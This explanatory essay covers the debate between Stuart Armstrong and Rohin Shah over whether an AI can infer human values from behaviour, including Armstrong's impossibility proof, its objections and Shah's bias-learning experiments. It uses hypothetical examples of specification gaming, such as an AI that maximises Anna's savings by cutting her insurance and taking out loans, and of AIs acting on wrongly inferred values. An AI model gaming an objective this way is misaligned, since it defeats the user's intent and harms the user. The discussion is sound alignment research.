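# Stuart Armstrong and Rohin Shah on whether an AI can learn human values from human behaviour

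## What ambitious value learning is, and how the two researchers came to write about it

Ambitious value learning is a proposal for deciding what a very capable AI system should aim at. A learning algorithm infers an explicit utility function from data on human behaviour, rather than designers writing the aim down themselves, and the AI then maximises that function. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how good they are. The proposal is ambitious because the function must capture what people care about so well that an AI far more capable than they are could maximise it and make the world better for them than they could have made it themselves.

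Garriga Alonso (2019), announcing a Cambridge reading group in *Ambitious Value Learning*, called this the "traditional" research agenda of AI safety, and almost the only one available to someone who pictures an AI as pursuing long-term goals. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher, and Rohin Shah, a computer scientist, wrote at length between 2017 and 2019 about whether it could work. They agreed on the central obstacle but disagreed about what to do next.

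### The specification problem

Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, presented the idea as a candidate answer to what he calls the specification problem, "the problem of defining the behavior that we would want to see" from an AI system. He stressed the word "defining", because a definition may require infinite computing power, or asking a human endless questions, and still count as a solution if it would produce the right behaviour in theory. In chess, for example, "play the move that does best against perfect replies, all the way to the end of the game" defines perfect play exactly, though no computer can search that far. Nobody has an equally exact definition of "act well on behalf of humanity".

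Shah also borrowed a distinction from researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The ideal specification is what the designers want, and the design specification is the objective they actually give the system. Solving the specification problem means making the two match. Ambitious value learning is one proposed way to do this. Another is HCH, which defines the right answer to a question as the answer a person would give with the help of many copies of that person, each of whom can consult further copies. A third is indirect normativity, which defines the goal by what an idealised process of human reflection would conclude.

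For the sake of argument, Shah assumed a particular kind of AI. It contains an explicit utility function U and chooses whichever action has the highest expected utility. For each action a, the system considers every history h that might follow, multiplies the score U(h) by the probability of h given a, and adds up the results:

expected utility of a = Σ P(h | a) × U(h), summed over all histories h.

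Because the function scores whole histories, it can reflect how a situation came about as well as the situation itself. For example, a broken promise can lower the score of a history that ends pleasantly. In the opening post, Shah noted the usual reasons for this picture of AI but did not defend it. One of those reasons is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Later in the sequence, he asked whether the picture is right.

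What such an AI does depends on U. Shah thought designers were unlikely to succeed by thinking hard and writing U down, because even a small error in the objective can lead to bad results. Suppose Anna wants help with saving money and tells a powerful AI to maximise the balance of her savings account. To get the highest balance, the AI would leave her with no health insurance and no meals out, and take out a large loan paid straight into the account. If she forbids loans, the AI can use another loophole. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores highly on the objective as written but defeats its purpose. Shah cited experience with specification gaming, along with more conceptual arguments, as grounds for giving up on hand-written goals.

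Learning from data might work better, because machine learning is good at narrowing a vast space of hypotheses down to the correct one. No programmer can write out the rule that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, but an algorithm can find a workable rule from enough labelled pictures. The hope behind ambitious value learning is that an algorithm can learn human values from human behaviour in the same way.

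### Inferring values from behaviour

Anna's finances can also illustrate the debate's central concepts. She tells her friends she is saving for a flat, but by the twentieth of most months she has spent her whole salary.

Her policy is what she would do in every situation, including situations that never come up. It covers what she would buy if her pay doubled, if the shop were closed, or if her mother were standing beside her. Her bank statements are a small sample of it. A reward function, like a utility function, is a rule that scores outcomes or actions, and the difference between the two does not matter for this debate. Anna's reward function would have to score a dinner with friends against another step towards the flat.

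Ordinary reinforcement learning, a standard way of training AI systems, starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Ambitious value learning is closely related to IRL, but Shah pointed out that much IRL research has the more modest aim of imitating a human demonstrator. An imitator can at best match the person it copies. That may be enough for driving a car, but an AI that managed Anna's money by imitating her perfectly would run out by the twentieth, just as she does.

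To do better than Anna on her behalf, an AI needs to know what she was trying to achieve and where she fell short. Shah uses the term "mistake model" for an assumption about how and when people fail to act on their values.

Suppose Anna buys a jacket for 100 euros. By her own values, the jacket is worth 10 points, and the same money in savings would be worth s points to her later. If she never makes mistakes, her purchase implies that s is below 10. Now suppose instead that she counts future benefits at half their real worth whenever a present one is available. When she buys the jacket, the savings count for only s/2 in her decision, so the purchase implies only that s is below 20. Suppose also that on the first of the month, before she had seen any jacket, she scheduled a transfer to her savings account for the fifteenth, then cancelled it to pay for the jacket. On the first, both the savings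 and anything she might buy with the money lay in the future, so the bias did not affect her choice, and choosing the savings over a purchase worth 10 implies that s is above 10. Under this mistake model, s lies between 10 and 20, the jacket was an error, and a helpful AI would have protected the transfer. An observer who saw the same behaviour but allowed for no mistakes would have to treat the cancelled transfer as a change of mind, and would build an AI that helped Anna cancel it.

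Some proposals also contain a mistake model without mentioning it. In the comments under Shah's post, Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, suggested learning values in two stages. The AI would first find out how people want their lives to go while they work out what they value, perhaps in a safe setting with time to think and talk. It would then learn the full utility function only from lives of that kind. Shah restated this as a mistake model in which people may be mistaken in anything they do, except when they talk about how they want their lives to go. He thought this was better than most mistake models, but still an assumption that somebody has to build in and that may be false. Dai replied that he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go as well. Shah agreed, but added that the resulting utility function might still be close enough to the truth for a great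 future. The function would therefore have to be good enough to maximise but not perfect, though nobody in the exchange could say how far from perfect it could be.

### The idealised setting

Shah asked whether ambitious value learning is feasible if the AI's designers have unlimited computing power and data. Besides using records of what people have done and their answers to questions, the designers can place a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulated world, with false memories of the life that led up to it, and record what the person does. They could see how Anna handles her salary if she remembers a childhood in poverty, a bankruptcy, or winning a lottery. In effect, they can observe her entire policy. If an objection still holds under these conditions, a shortage of data can't be the reason.

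The conditions also explain why Shah called ambitious value learning a solution to the specification problem only. It may seem that anyone with a good utility function has solved AI safety altogether. With finite computing power and data that would not follow, and Shah listed three practical problems that his assumptions set aside:

- The AI might act on its estimate of the utility function before the estimate has settled, for instance by rearranging Anna's finances after a week of bank statements.
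- The world might change so much that the learned function no longer holds. Researchers call this distributional shift. A function fitted to Anna's choices among ordinary goods may give absurd scores to goods that did not exist when the algorithm learned it.
- The learning process might get stuck in a local minimum, a solution that no small adjustment improves although a much better one exists elsewhere. This can spoil the learning of the function, and the maximising of it too.

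Most of the posts that followed kept to the idealised setting. One discussed the practical difficulties of inferring a utility function by IRL, but still assumed that the AI could maximise the inferred function perfectly.

Dai observed a problem that these conditions leave open. Someone given different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so false memories would change what the designers want to measure. Shah said he would not tackle the issue in the sequence, but he suggested a way round it, which is to take Anna as she is today, leave her real memories alone, and vary only what happens to her from now on. He conceded that if a person's values are still undetermined going forward, the problem extends well beyond ambitious value learning to any design in which an AI maximises a utility function.

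Another reader questioned whether a "true" utility function exists, since people contradict themselves and so break the conditions under which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies. Shah replied that one could imagine ranking every possible sequence of actions, taking the best one, and calling the right utility function one for which that sequence is optimal. Such a function exists as long as the ranking does. The reader objected that "best" is as hard to pin down as "true", because anyone ranking the sequences would worry at every step about judging wrongly by a standard that nobody can properly describe. Shah granted that he was speaking normatively and assuming some best mistake model. The objection seems sound, because even with unlimited data on what Anna would do, the designers would still need a standard for telling which of her actions were mistakes.

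### Three meanings of "feasible"

The question of whether ambitious value learning is feasible can mean three different things. The first is whether it is possible in principle from behaviour alone. This means that an observer who knew Anna's complete policy, but assumed nothing about how well it serves her values, could work out what those values are. This is a question of logic, which a proof can settle. The second is whether it is possible with added assumptions, such as that Anna gives future benefits half their weight. The answer depends on whether anybody can find the right assumptions, and on how much damage a slightly wrong one does. The third is whether the project is worth pursuing compared with other designs for safe AI, some of which need no complete utility function. This is a judgement about where researchers should spend their effort.

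Armstrong proved that behaviour alone does not reveal human values, even in principle. That leaves open whether an AI could learn them from behaviour plus assumptions, and Armstrong later set out a plan to supply those assumptions. A method that worked this way could still be a worse choice than the alternatives. Shah draws on the proof in his case against ambitious value learning, but he also questions whether it is the right aim.

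### Armstrong, Shah and the order of events

When Armstrong wrote his proof, he was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, a University of Oxford centre that studied large questions about humanity's prospects and closed in April 2024. In a biography for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, he said his work at Oxford included how to define an AI's goals and map "humanity's partially defined values" into them. Rebecca Gorman told Fortune (2023) that she met him at a talk he gave on how an AI will wrongly deduce what people want if it has only data about their behaviour. The two later founded Aligned AI, a benefit corporation that launched in February 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Aligned AI*. An undated profile from a booking firm, AI Speakers Agency's *Dr. Stuart Armstrong*, lists him as the company's chief technology officer, and Aligned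 AI was still posting on social media in November 2025.

Shah was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and edited the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research in the field. He now works at Google DeepMind. In a 2026 interview, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced him as head of AGI alignment and safety there (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) described seven areas of research, from monitoring the written reasoning of AI models to testing them for sabotage. None attempts to infer a utility function from human behaviour. The closest is work on what experiments can reveal about the beliefs, goals and intentions of agents, with AI systems as the practical target. In that work, the team proved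 that an observer can identify some of a competent agent's implicit beliefs from its behaviour without strong assumptions about its rationality. The theorem covers beliefs rather than values, so it does not resolve Anna's case.

The main writings appeared within about two years:

- October 2017: Armstrong posts "Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…", which sets out the argument of his proof.
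- December 2017: Armstrong and Sören Mindermann release a paper that develops the argument formally.
- Late 2018 to February 2019: Shah publishes the sequence of posts that makes up Shah's *Value Learning* (2018–2019). He fills much of its first part with other people's writing, and Armstrong's post of 2017 stands third. That part ends on 11 November 2018, the part on narrower kinds of value learning begins on 10 January 2019, and the conclusion follows on 3 February.
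- 2019: Armstrong publishes a research agenda for supplying the assumptions that behaviour cannot, and Shah responds to it.

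## Armstrong's proof that behaviour alone does not reveal values

Armstrong (2017), in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, began with H, an agent far simpler than a person, in a world with three buttons. H can press B(0) or B(1), and an outside observer can press X. H starts by pressing B(0) every turn. It switches to B(1) when the observer presses X, and switches back when the observer presses X again. After a large number of turns, it shuts off. This is H's whole program, so anyone who has read it can predict H perfectly.

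Armstrong then asked what H wants, and offered three reward functions. R(0) counts presses of B(0), and R(1) counts presses of B(1). R(2) counts presses of whichever button H is currently programmed to press, which is B(0) after an even number of presses of X and B(1) after an odd number. Suppose H runs for ten turns and the observer presses X once, after the sixth turn. H scores 6 by R(0), 4 by R(1) and 10 by R(2).

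Each of the three has a natural interpretation. If H wants R(0), X is like coercive brain surgery. If H wants R(1), X frees H from annoying social obligations. If H wants R(2), X changes which button gives H pleasure, and H never makes a mistake. The choice matters to anyone trying to help H. An AI that took R(0) for H's reward would keep the observer away from X. With R(1) it would press X at once, and with R(2) it would have no reason to do either.

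Some readers doubted that H wants anything. One compared it to a retractable pen, which stops leaving marks when somebody presses the button, and asked why the answer to what H values was not simply "none". Armstrong replied that many human values behave like H, because they are swayed by considerations that people aren't sure are relevant to what they value. He also mentioned a chess program that holds on to its bishops. It might aim to keep them, or it might aim to win but overrate bishops because of a programming error.

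### Planners, rewards and a slice of cake

To pose the same question about people, Armstrong divided a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner holds all of the person's rationality, bias and error. Formally, it is a map from reward functions to policies: given any reward function, it returns the policy of a person who has it. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if

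p(R) = π.

The observer knows π and wants R, but p is unknown too, so there is one equation with two unknowns.

For example, Anna can have salad or cake at lunch every day. She picks salad when the cake is out of sight and cake when it is on the table. Most people would say she wants salad but gives in to temptation. In the formalism, that means salad scores +1 and cake −1, and her planner picks the higher-scoring dish when the cake is out of sight but picks the cake whenever she can see it.

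At least four other pairs produce exactly the same lunches:

| Pair | Reward function | Planner | What an AI maximising the reward would serve | Score by the sensible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Salad +1, cake −1 | Picks the higher score, but takes cake if it is in view | Salad both times | 2 |
| Fully rational | 1 for salad when the cake is hidden and for cake when it is in view, otherwise 0 | Always picks the higher score | Salad, then cake | 0 |
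| Fully anti-rational | −1 for salad when the cake is hidden and for cake when it is in view, otherwise 0 | Always picks the lower score | Cake, then salad | 0 |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows Anna's policy whatever the reward | Anything | Anywhere from −2 to 2 |
| Sensible, signs flipped | Salad −1, cake +1 | Picks the lower score, but takes cake if it is in view | Cake both times | −2 |

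The last two columns cover two lunches, one with the cake hidden and one with it in view. In the flipped pair, Anna loves cake. When it is hidden, she perversely chooses salad, which she likes less, and when it is in view, she takes it on impulse. This story is absurd, but it predicts every lunch correctly. If an AI believed this story, it would serve her cake every day.

### What the paper proves

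Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assumed that the observer knows the person's policy and surroundings perfectly, and asked what follows about the reward function. Their Theorem 1 states that any reward function R is compatible with any policy π, because there is always a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner is the indifferent planner, which returns π whatever reward function it receives. Anna's lunches are therefore compatible with either a love of soup or a wish to be hungry. Behaviour hardly restricts the planner either, because any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. They call the proof trivial and liken the result to David Hume's point that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without some further premise.

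The next result concerns how badly an AI could do if it acted in this ignorance. Regret is the value lost, by a given reward function, compared with the best possible policy. If Anna's sensible reward is the true one, an AI that believes the flipped pair has a regret of 4 over the two lunches. Everitt and colleagues had proved a lower bound on regret for an agent that sees only a corrupted version of its reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann applied it to an observer who sees only an imperfect version of the best behaviour. Writing σ for the policy the AI follows, the bound is

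max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ × max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R).

Whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret. Pairing each reward function with its negative shows why. Suppose that under reward function R the best policy earns b, the worst earns w, and the AI's policy earns v. The AI loses b − v if the true reward is R, and v − w if it is −R. These losses add up to b − w, so at least one is half that or more. At Anna's lunches, where scores run from −1 to 1, the worst possible regret is 4. An AI that tossed a coin each time would lose at most 2 on average, while one with a fixed menu could lose the full 4.

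This part of the paper contained little that was new. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that the regret theorem was already in Everitt and colleagues' work. The reviewer considered the finding about simplicity the main contribution.

Theorem 1 is a No Free Lunch theorem, one of a family of results showing that no learning method can succeed if it treats all hypotheses alike. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong at first thought it might work here too. To test the idea, he and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A one-line program can print a million sevens, so they have low complexity, but a million random digits have high complexity because a program can do little better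 than list them.

The indifferent, fully rational and fully anti-rational pairs are examples of degenerate pairs, which fit the behaviour perfectly but give the observer no sensible account of what the person wants. They are also easy to build from any compatible pair. Running that pair's planner on its reward function gives π. A few more lines of code define a planner that ignores its input and returns π, and combining it with a reward of zero gives the indifferent pair. For the fully rational pair, a few different lines use π to define a reward function that gives 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the highest immediate reward. Negating both this planner and this reward function gives the fully anti-rational pair.

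How much these conversions lengthen a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore called a language c-reasonable if no conversion, including flipping both signs, lengthens the shortest program for any pair by more than c.

By Proposition 7, all three degenerate pairs are at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair compatible with the person's policy. This follows from applying the conversions to that simplest pair. If its shortest program is 1,000,000 bits long and c is 200 bits, each degenerate pair has a program of at most 1,000,200 bits.

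By Proposition 8, flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward in a compatible pair changes the pair's complexity by at most c. The reading in which Anna wants salad is therefore about as simple as the one in which she wants cake.

The proofs of both propositions assume that the language is c-reasonable. There is no proof that ordinary languages meet this condition with a small c, but there is a good argument for it, since picking the highest-scoring action takes little more than a loop and a comparison. The NIPS reviewer of an earlier draft wanted an upper bound on c, because the number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit. If c were large, a great many other pairs could be simpler than the degenerate ones.

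### The part that remains a conjecture

The propositions show that the degenerate pairs have close to the lowest possible complexity. Occam's razor would choose them over the sensible pair only if the sensible pair is more complex, which is the paper's Conjecture 9. Armstrong and Mindermann could not prove it, because "sensible" here means "in line with human judgements about rationality", and nobody has a formal definition of those judgements. Having such a definition would probably be enough to solve the original problem.

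Their argument for the conjecture starts from the amount of information a sensible pair has to contain. One example is anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a later estimate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to record how strong this bias is for each product and each person, and do the same for every other bias. In Anna's case, the sensible pair implies that she loses 2 points whenever the cake is in view. Under the fully rational pair she never loses points, so that pair has no losses to record.

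A sensible pair for Anna may be large and still be easy to derive from her policy, so the paper also argues that the policy does not settle the pair's details. People disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians, asked about the same behaviour, explained it in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky showed people the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which common answers violate expected utility theory, and found that they disagreed about which answers were rational. Some participants changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one side. Even the order of the questions in a survey can affect how people describe their own values. A sensible pair for Anna would therefore contain information about whoever drew it up, including their culture and how they were asked the question, that her choice of lunches does not provide.

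The last piece of evidence is that thinkers have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that leads from behaviour to values. The best-known explicit attempt is the economists' theory of revealed preference, which assumes that people choose what they want and so leaves no room for mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann offered this failure as an indication, not a proof. The evidence of disagreement seems the strongest of the three, because if two careful people can divide the same behaviour differently into values and mistakes, at least one of them is using something other than the behaviour.

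### Why more observation does not help

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew that the same behaviour can fit more than one reward function, but the older ambiguities are less serious. Doubling all of Anna's scores, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change what she prefers, so it doesn't matter that an observer can't detect it. Other ambiguities arise because the observer has seen too few kinds of choice. Someone who has only seen Anna choose between salad and cake can't tell how she ranks soup, but can find out by offering her soup. If she always chose in her own best interest, observing her in a wide enough range of situations would resolve every ambiguity of this second kind.

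New observations cannot resolve the ambiguity between planner and reward, because π already covers every possible situation and all compatible pairs predict the same choice in each. Questioning Anna does not help, because her answers are also behaviour. If she says that she wishes she had eaten the salad, then under the fully rational pair she says it because she wants to say it.

Examining a person's brain as well as her behaviour would still not reveal her values without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be relying on his confidence, which suggests that he has the better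 hand. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if a variable labelled "card estimate" really is an estimate from the cards. A brain has no labels, so an observer would have to make assumptions about what each part of it represents.

### Objections to the proof

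The most technical objection is that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the single character "0" encodes the sensible pair and every rival needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and their condition of c-reasonableness is meant to exclude such languages. They also accept that nobody has a satisfactory general definition of a reasonable language. This does little to weaken their argument, because anyone designing a language to favour the sensible pair would need to know that pair beforehand.

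Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. One alternative also counts running time, because a degenerate pair may have a short program that runs slowly. But the indifferent planner never uses its reward function, so it runs about as fast as the policy itself, and the paper shows how to speed up the other two if planners may read a reward function's code. Another suggestion is to require that planner and reward be about equally complex. A pair that is indifferent in half of all situations and fully rational in the other half could meet that requirement without being any more sensible. When Shah reposted Armstrong's piece in 2018, he took the proof as a sign that regularisation, which machine learning uses to favour simple answers, would fail too.

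Daniel Kokotajlo made a more damaging criticism of Conjecture 9 in 2019. He pointed out that the sensible pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the person's policy, π. The shortest program for π would then be the sensible planner applied to the sensible reward. Every degenerate pair would have to contain that program plus a wrapper, so a search that tried the shortest programs first would reach the sensible pair before any degenerate one. Kokotajlo argued that none of the paper's evidence rules this out. He added that the paper's reasoning would also discredit Occam's razor in physics, where the history of the universe can be split into a degenerate pair of empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that happens.

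Armstrong agreed that the conjecture had much weaker formal support than the propositions, but he defended it by comparing pairs to compressed files. A degenerate pair unpacks into the policy and almost nothing else. The sensible pair also unpacks into a detailed account of the person's biases, so it should be larger unless a short recipe can derive those biases from the policy. Kokotajlo answered that the existence of such a recipe was the point in dispute. Armstrong conceded that one might exist, but thought it telling that nobody had found it. Kokotajlo did not believe in the recipe either, but he suspected that Occam's razor would fall short for other reasons, partly because a mature theory of the brain would probably not divide neatly into a planner and a reward. The conjecture is thus plausible but unproved, and without it the paper does not establish that a search for the simplest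 pair would go wrong.

The comparison with physics is less persuasive. With unlimited data, including data on what would have happened under other conditions, a physicist would have nothing left to find out, whereas an observer with the same complete knowledge of Anna would still have to decide which of her lunches were mistakes. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong considered a rival to general relativity that makes exactly the same predictions. No data could distinguish the two theories, but this would not matter, because both would predict equally well. Anna's sensible and flipped rewards also go with identical predictions, but an AI would serve her salad if it used the sensible reward and cake if it used the flipped one. Even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis were true, the AI's choice would depend on how much complexity two minus signs add in the chosen programming language.

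A reader of Armstrong's repost proposed counting a pair as compatible only if it fits both what people do and everything they have said about themselves, such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now". Taken at face value, remarks like these rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong replied that an AI cannot take them at face value without first knowing when people are truthful and what their words refer to, and it does not learn either from observation. Shah had answered Wei Dai's two-stage proposal in much the same way.

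Another reader thought that a few obvious constraints would be enough. The reader had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich, when self-injury was just as possible. The flipped reading implied that the reader had wanted the injury, and the indifferent one implied that the reader didn't care either way, so this one example seemed enough to discard both. Armstrong agreed that such examples quickly eliminate the pairs he had listed, but replied that those were a handful out of an immense number. Very many of the wrong reward functions that remain are simpler than the right one, he said, and ruling them all out would take as much information as writing down the right one by hand.

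When pressed for details, the reader suggested scoring each pair on how well it predicts behaviour, how simple its two parts are, and how highly its reward function rates what people actually do. Anna's lunches show a weakness in the last criterion. The sensible reward gives her actual choices +1 and −1, and the flipped one gives them −1 and +1, so both total 0. The fully rational reward totals 2. Over a longer record, in which Anna mostly acts in her own interest, the criterion would count against the flipped reading. But it would still favour a reading in which she never errs over the sensible one, in which she sometimes does. The knife example also relied on the reader already knowing that people do not want to stab themselves.

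People use this sort of knowledge all the time, which is how they can infer each other's values even though the theorem applies to them too. In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong gave the example of a company training a neural network to detect clickbait. Clickbait is roughly what people are likely to click on but would not ultimately want to see, so nobody can label examples of it without judging what users want. The programmers use their own judgement, which mostly works because evolution has given humans very similar assumptions about each other's aims and lapses. An AI does not share those assumptions unless somebody builds them in. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, and propose finding the smallest set that would let an AI learn the rest from behaviour.

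## Shah's case against ambitious value learning

Armstrong took his proof as a reason to look for the missing assumptions. Shah made it one step in the longer argument of *Value Learning*. The first part of the sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that is to do better for people than they can do for themselves must know what mistakes they make. Shah took this from a post of 2015 by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.
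2. No algorithm can learn people's mistakes and their values together from behaviour alone. This is Armstrong's result.
3. Designers could write down a mistake model themselves, but people are so complicated that any such model will be wrong somewhere.
4. A wrong mistake model can lead to badly wrong values, even if it predicts behaviour well. The source is Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, together with a second post that Steinhardt wrote with Owain Evans.
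5. Ambitious value learning can therefore succeed only if some method finds a utility function that is good enough to maximise in spite of errors in its assumptions.

### Why an AI has to model mistakes

Christiano posed the task in the idealised setting that Shah later used, and called it the easy goal inference problem. In this setting, the designers know a person's complete policy and only need to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano thought even this version was far from solved.

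Machine learning normally measures success by accurate prediction, and a perfectly accurate model of Anna would only imitate her. Christiano therefore called the part of the model that marks some of her behaviour as error "the main affair". He expected it to be no easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. In narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, people act sensibly enough for a crude error model to work, but he doubted that one would work for designing a city or running a company.

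In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, the last post of the first part, Shah argued against settling for an AI that only matches human performance, because economic incentives would probably lead people to use unsafe techniques that perform better.

### What Shah did with Armstrong's post

In a note introducing Armstrong's post, Shah asked whether machine learning could learn the biases and the reward at the same time, and gave Armstrong's answer as "Not without more assumptions." Shah considered the argument about regularisation only suggestive, because the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. At first he thought the theorem resembled other No Free Lunch theorems, which he considered irrelevant to what machine learning can do in practice. In 2019 he still expected it to be a problem only in theory. His case therefore relies mostly on what happens after designers add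 assumptions.

The sequence's copy of the post omits the last two paragraphs of Armstrong's 2017 original, which opens with the words *humans have no values*. In those paragraphs, Armstrong observes that in practice people say a great deal about one another's rationality and desires. He asks what assumptions they must be making and whether AIs could make the same ones, and he promises a partial answer in later posts, with the anchoring bias as his example. The copy ends with "So it seems IRL must fail." It also omits two bracketed remarks, one of which says that an observer might learn more from the wiring of a person's brain, given extra assumptions.

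One reader of the copy took its last line as an unambiguous rejection of IRL. Armstrong replied that the post was old and that he did not want to throw IRL out, and wrote, "I want to make it work".

### How a wrong model misleads

Steinhardt calls a model mis-specified if no setting of its parameters matches the truth. Suppose two quantities follow the curve y = x², and a researcher fits a straight line to them. Data with x between 0 and 1 give a line with a slope of 1, while data with x between 9 and 10 give a slope of 19. More data from the same range would not help, because the error comes from the choice of a straight line.

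The problem is worse when the researcher wants to learn something nobody can observe, such as a utility function. Steinhardt imagined records of drinks purchases that leave out the weather. People buy cold drinks on warm days, so a model without temperature has to explain those purchases some other way, perhaps by linking them to another recorded variable that varies with the heat. A variable labelled "utility" in such a model may not represent the customer's actual utility.

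Steinhardt and Evans applied this to IRL. In one of their examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the actions correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all of them, but a small error in how it represents the plan might bring its accuracy below 99 per cent. An algorithm that selects for accurate prediction would then choose the wrong model. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, an AI using that model would have no reason to take it.

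A commenter objected that a capable AI would not persist with a straight line that fitted badly, but would try other models until one fitted. This works for curves, because a wrong model eventually makes a wrong prediction. Steinhardt proposed a similar remedy, which was to judge a model by its predictions across many hypothetical situations. But Steinhardt and Evans also described Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many hypothetical situations, but it may still be false, because he may be addicted or in denial. Armstrong proved that two mistake models can make all the same predictions and imply different values, so in this case the AI would never find a misfit.

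Even a mild assumption about human rationality can mislead an AI. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested having the AI assume that people pursue their values much better than chance. Another commenter asked what would happen if human actions, for reasons nobody yet understands, were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. An AI that assumed people do much better than chance would have to conclude that they want that future.

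### An attempt to learn the biases from data

Shah had already tested whether the mistake model could be learned from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to plan as a demonstrator plans, then worked backwards through the network from behaviour to reward. The paper had earlier circulated as *Inferring Reward Functions from Demonstrators with Unknown Biases*.

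The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One agent planned perfectly and five had biases. The "naive" agent gave in to small rewards on the way to a large one, much as Anna gives in to cake, while the "sophisticated" agent foresaw the temptation and took a detour. The myopic agent considered only nearby rewards, and the overconfident and underconfident agents misjudged the risk that a move would go astray. Each of the six also had a noisy version, making twelve agents in total. The researchers scored each method by planning perfectly for the reward it had inferred and measuring how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

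Both of the main methods assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah said he could not formalise this assumption. The code implemented it by using a single network for all tasks, because networks tend to favour simple solutions.

Each method also needed either known rewards or an assumption about the demonstrators. One was given the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations, learned the planner from those, and inferred the rewards for the remaining 1,000. The other had no true rewards and assumed that the demonstrators were close to optimal. It first trained its network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

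| Method | Reward earned, average of 12 demonstrators (%) | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator (%) | Optimal demonstrator's moves predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67.0 | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| Network, assumes a noisily rational demonstrator | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Network, learns biases from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Network, learns biases from a near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
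| Network, learns biases with neither aid | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| Exact planner for an optimal agent | 71.9 | 98.1 | 25.7 |

On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. The version without known rewards or a near-optimal start inferred a reward that was almost useless, as Armstrong's theorem would suggest, but it was the best at predicting what the optimal demonstrator would do on new grids. The exact planner was the worst at predicting, partly because several moves are often equally good, yet it obtained nearly all the available reward. These results support Christiano's view that predictive accuracy is the wrong measure.

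Shah and colleagues put more emphasis on what was lost by replacing the exact planner with a network. With an optimal demonstrator, the loss was about ten percentage points, which they judged to be much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their judgement holds for demonstrators without noise. But with the noisy version of the optimal agent, the exact planner earned only 8.7 per cent, and over all twelve demonstrators it did worse than either way of learning the biases.

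The biases were simulated and the tasks were simple, and according to the paper, real people probably have different biases in different tasks. Shah told Perry (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, that the results were somewhere in the middle, "maybe more on the negative side". Both successful methods also needed someone to supply an assumption about values or rationality.

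### How wrong a mistake model may be

In 2018, the case against slightly wrong models of human mistakes rested mainly on examples. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) gave it a mathematical basis. They studied the three standard models in IRL: a person who always chooses the best action, one who chooses better actions more often, and a related model of noisy choice called causal entropy maximisation. For each, they worked out exactly how a person's behaviour can differ from the model without making the inferred reward wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) concluded that a very mild misspecification can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

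This is not true in every case. Under the model in which Anna counts future benefits at half their worth, her buying the jacket implied that the savings were worth between 10 and 20 points to her. If the observer wrongly assumes that she counts them at 0.6 of their worth, the upper limit drops to about 16.7. If the true value is 18, that limit is only slightly too low.

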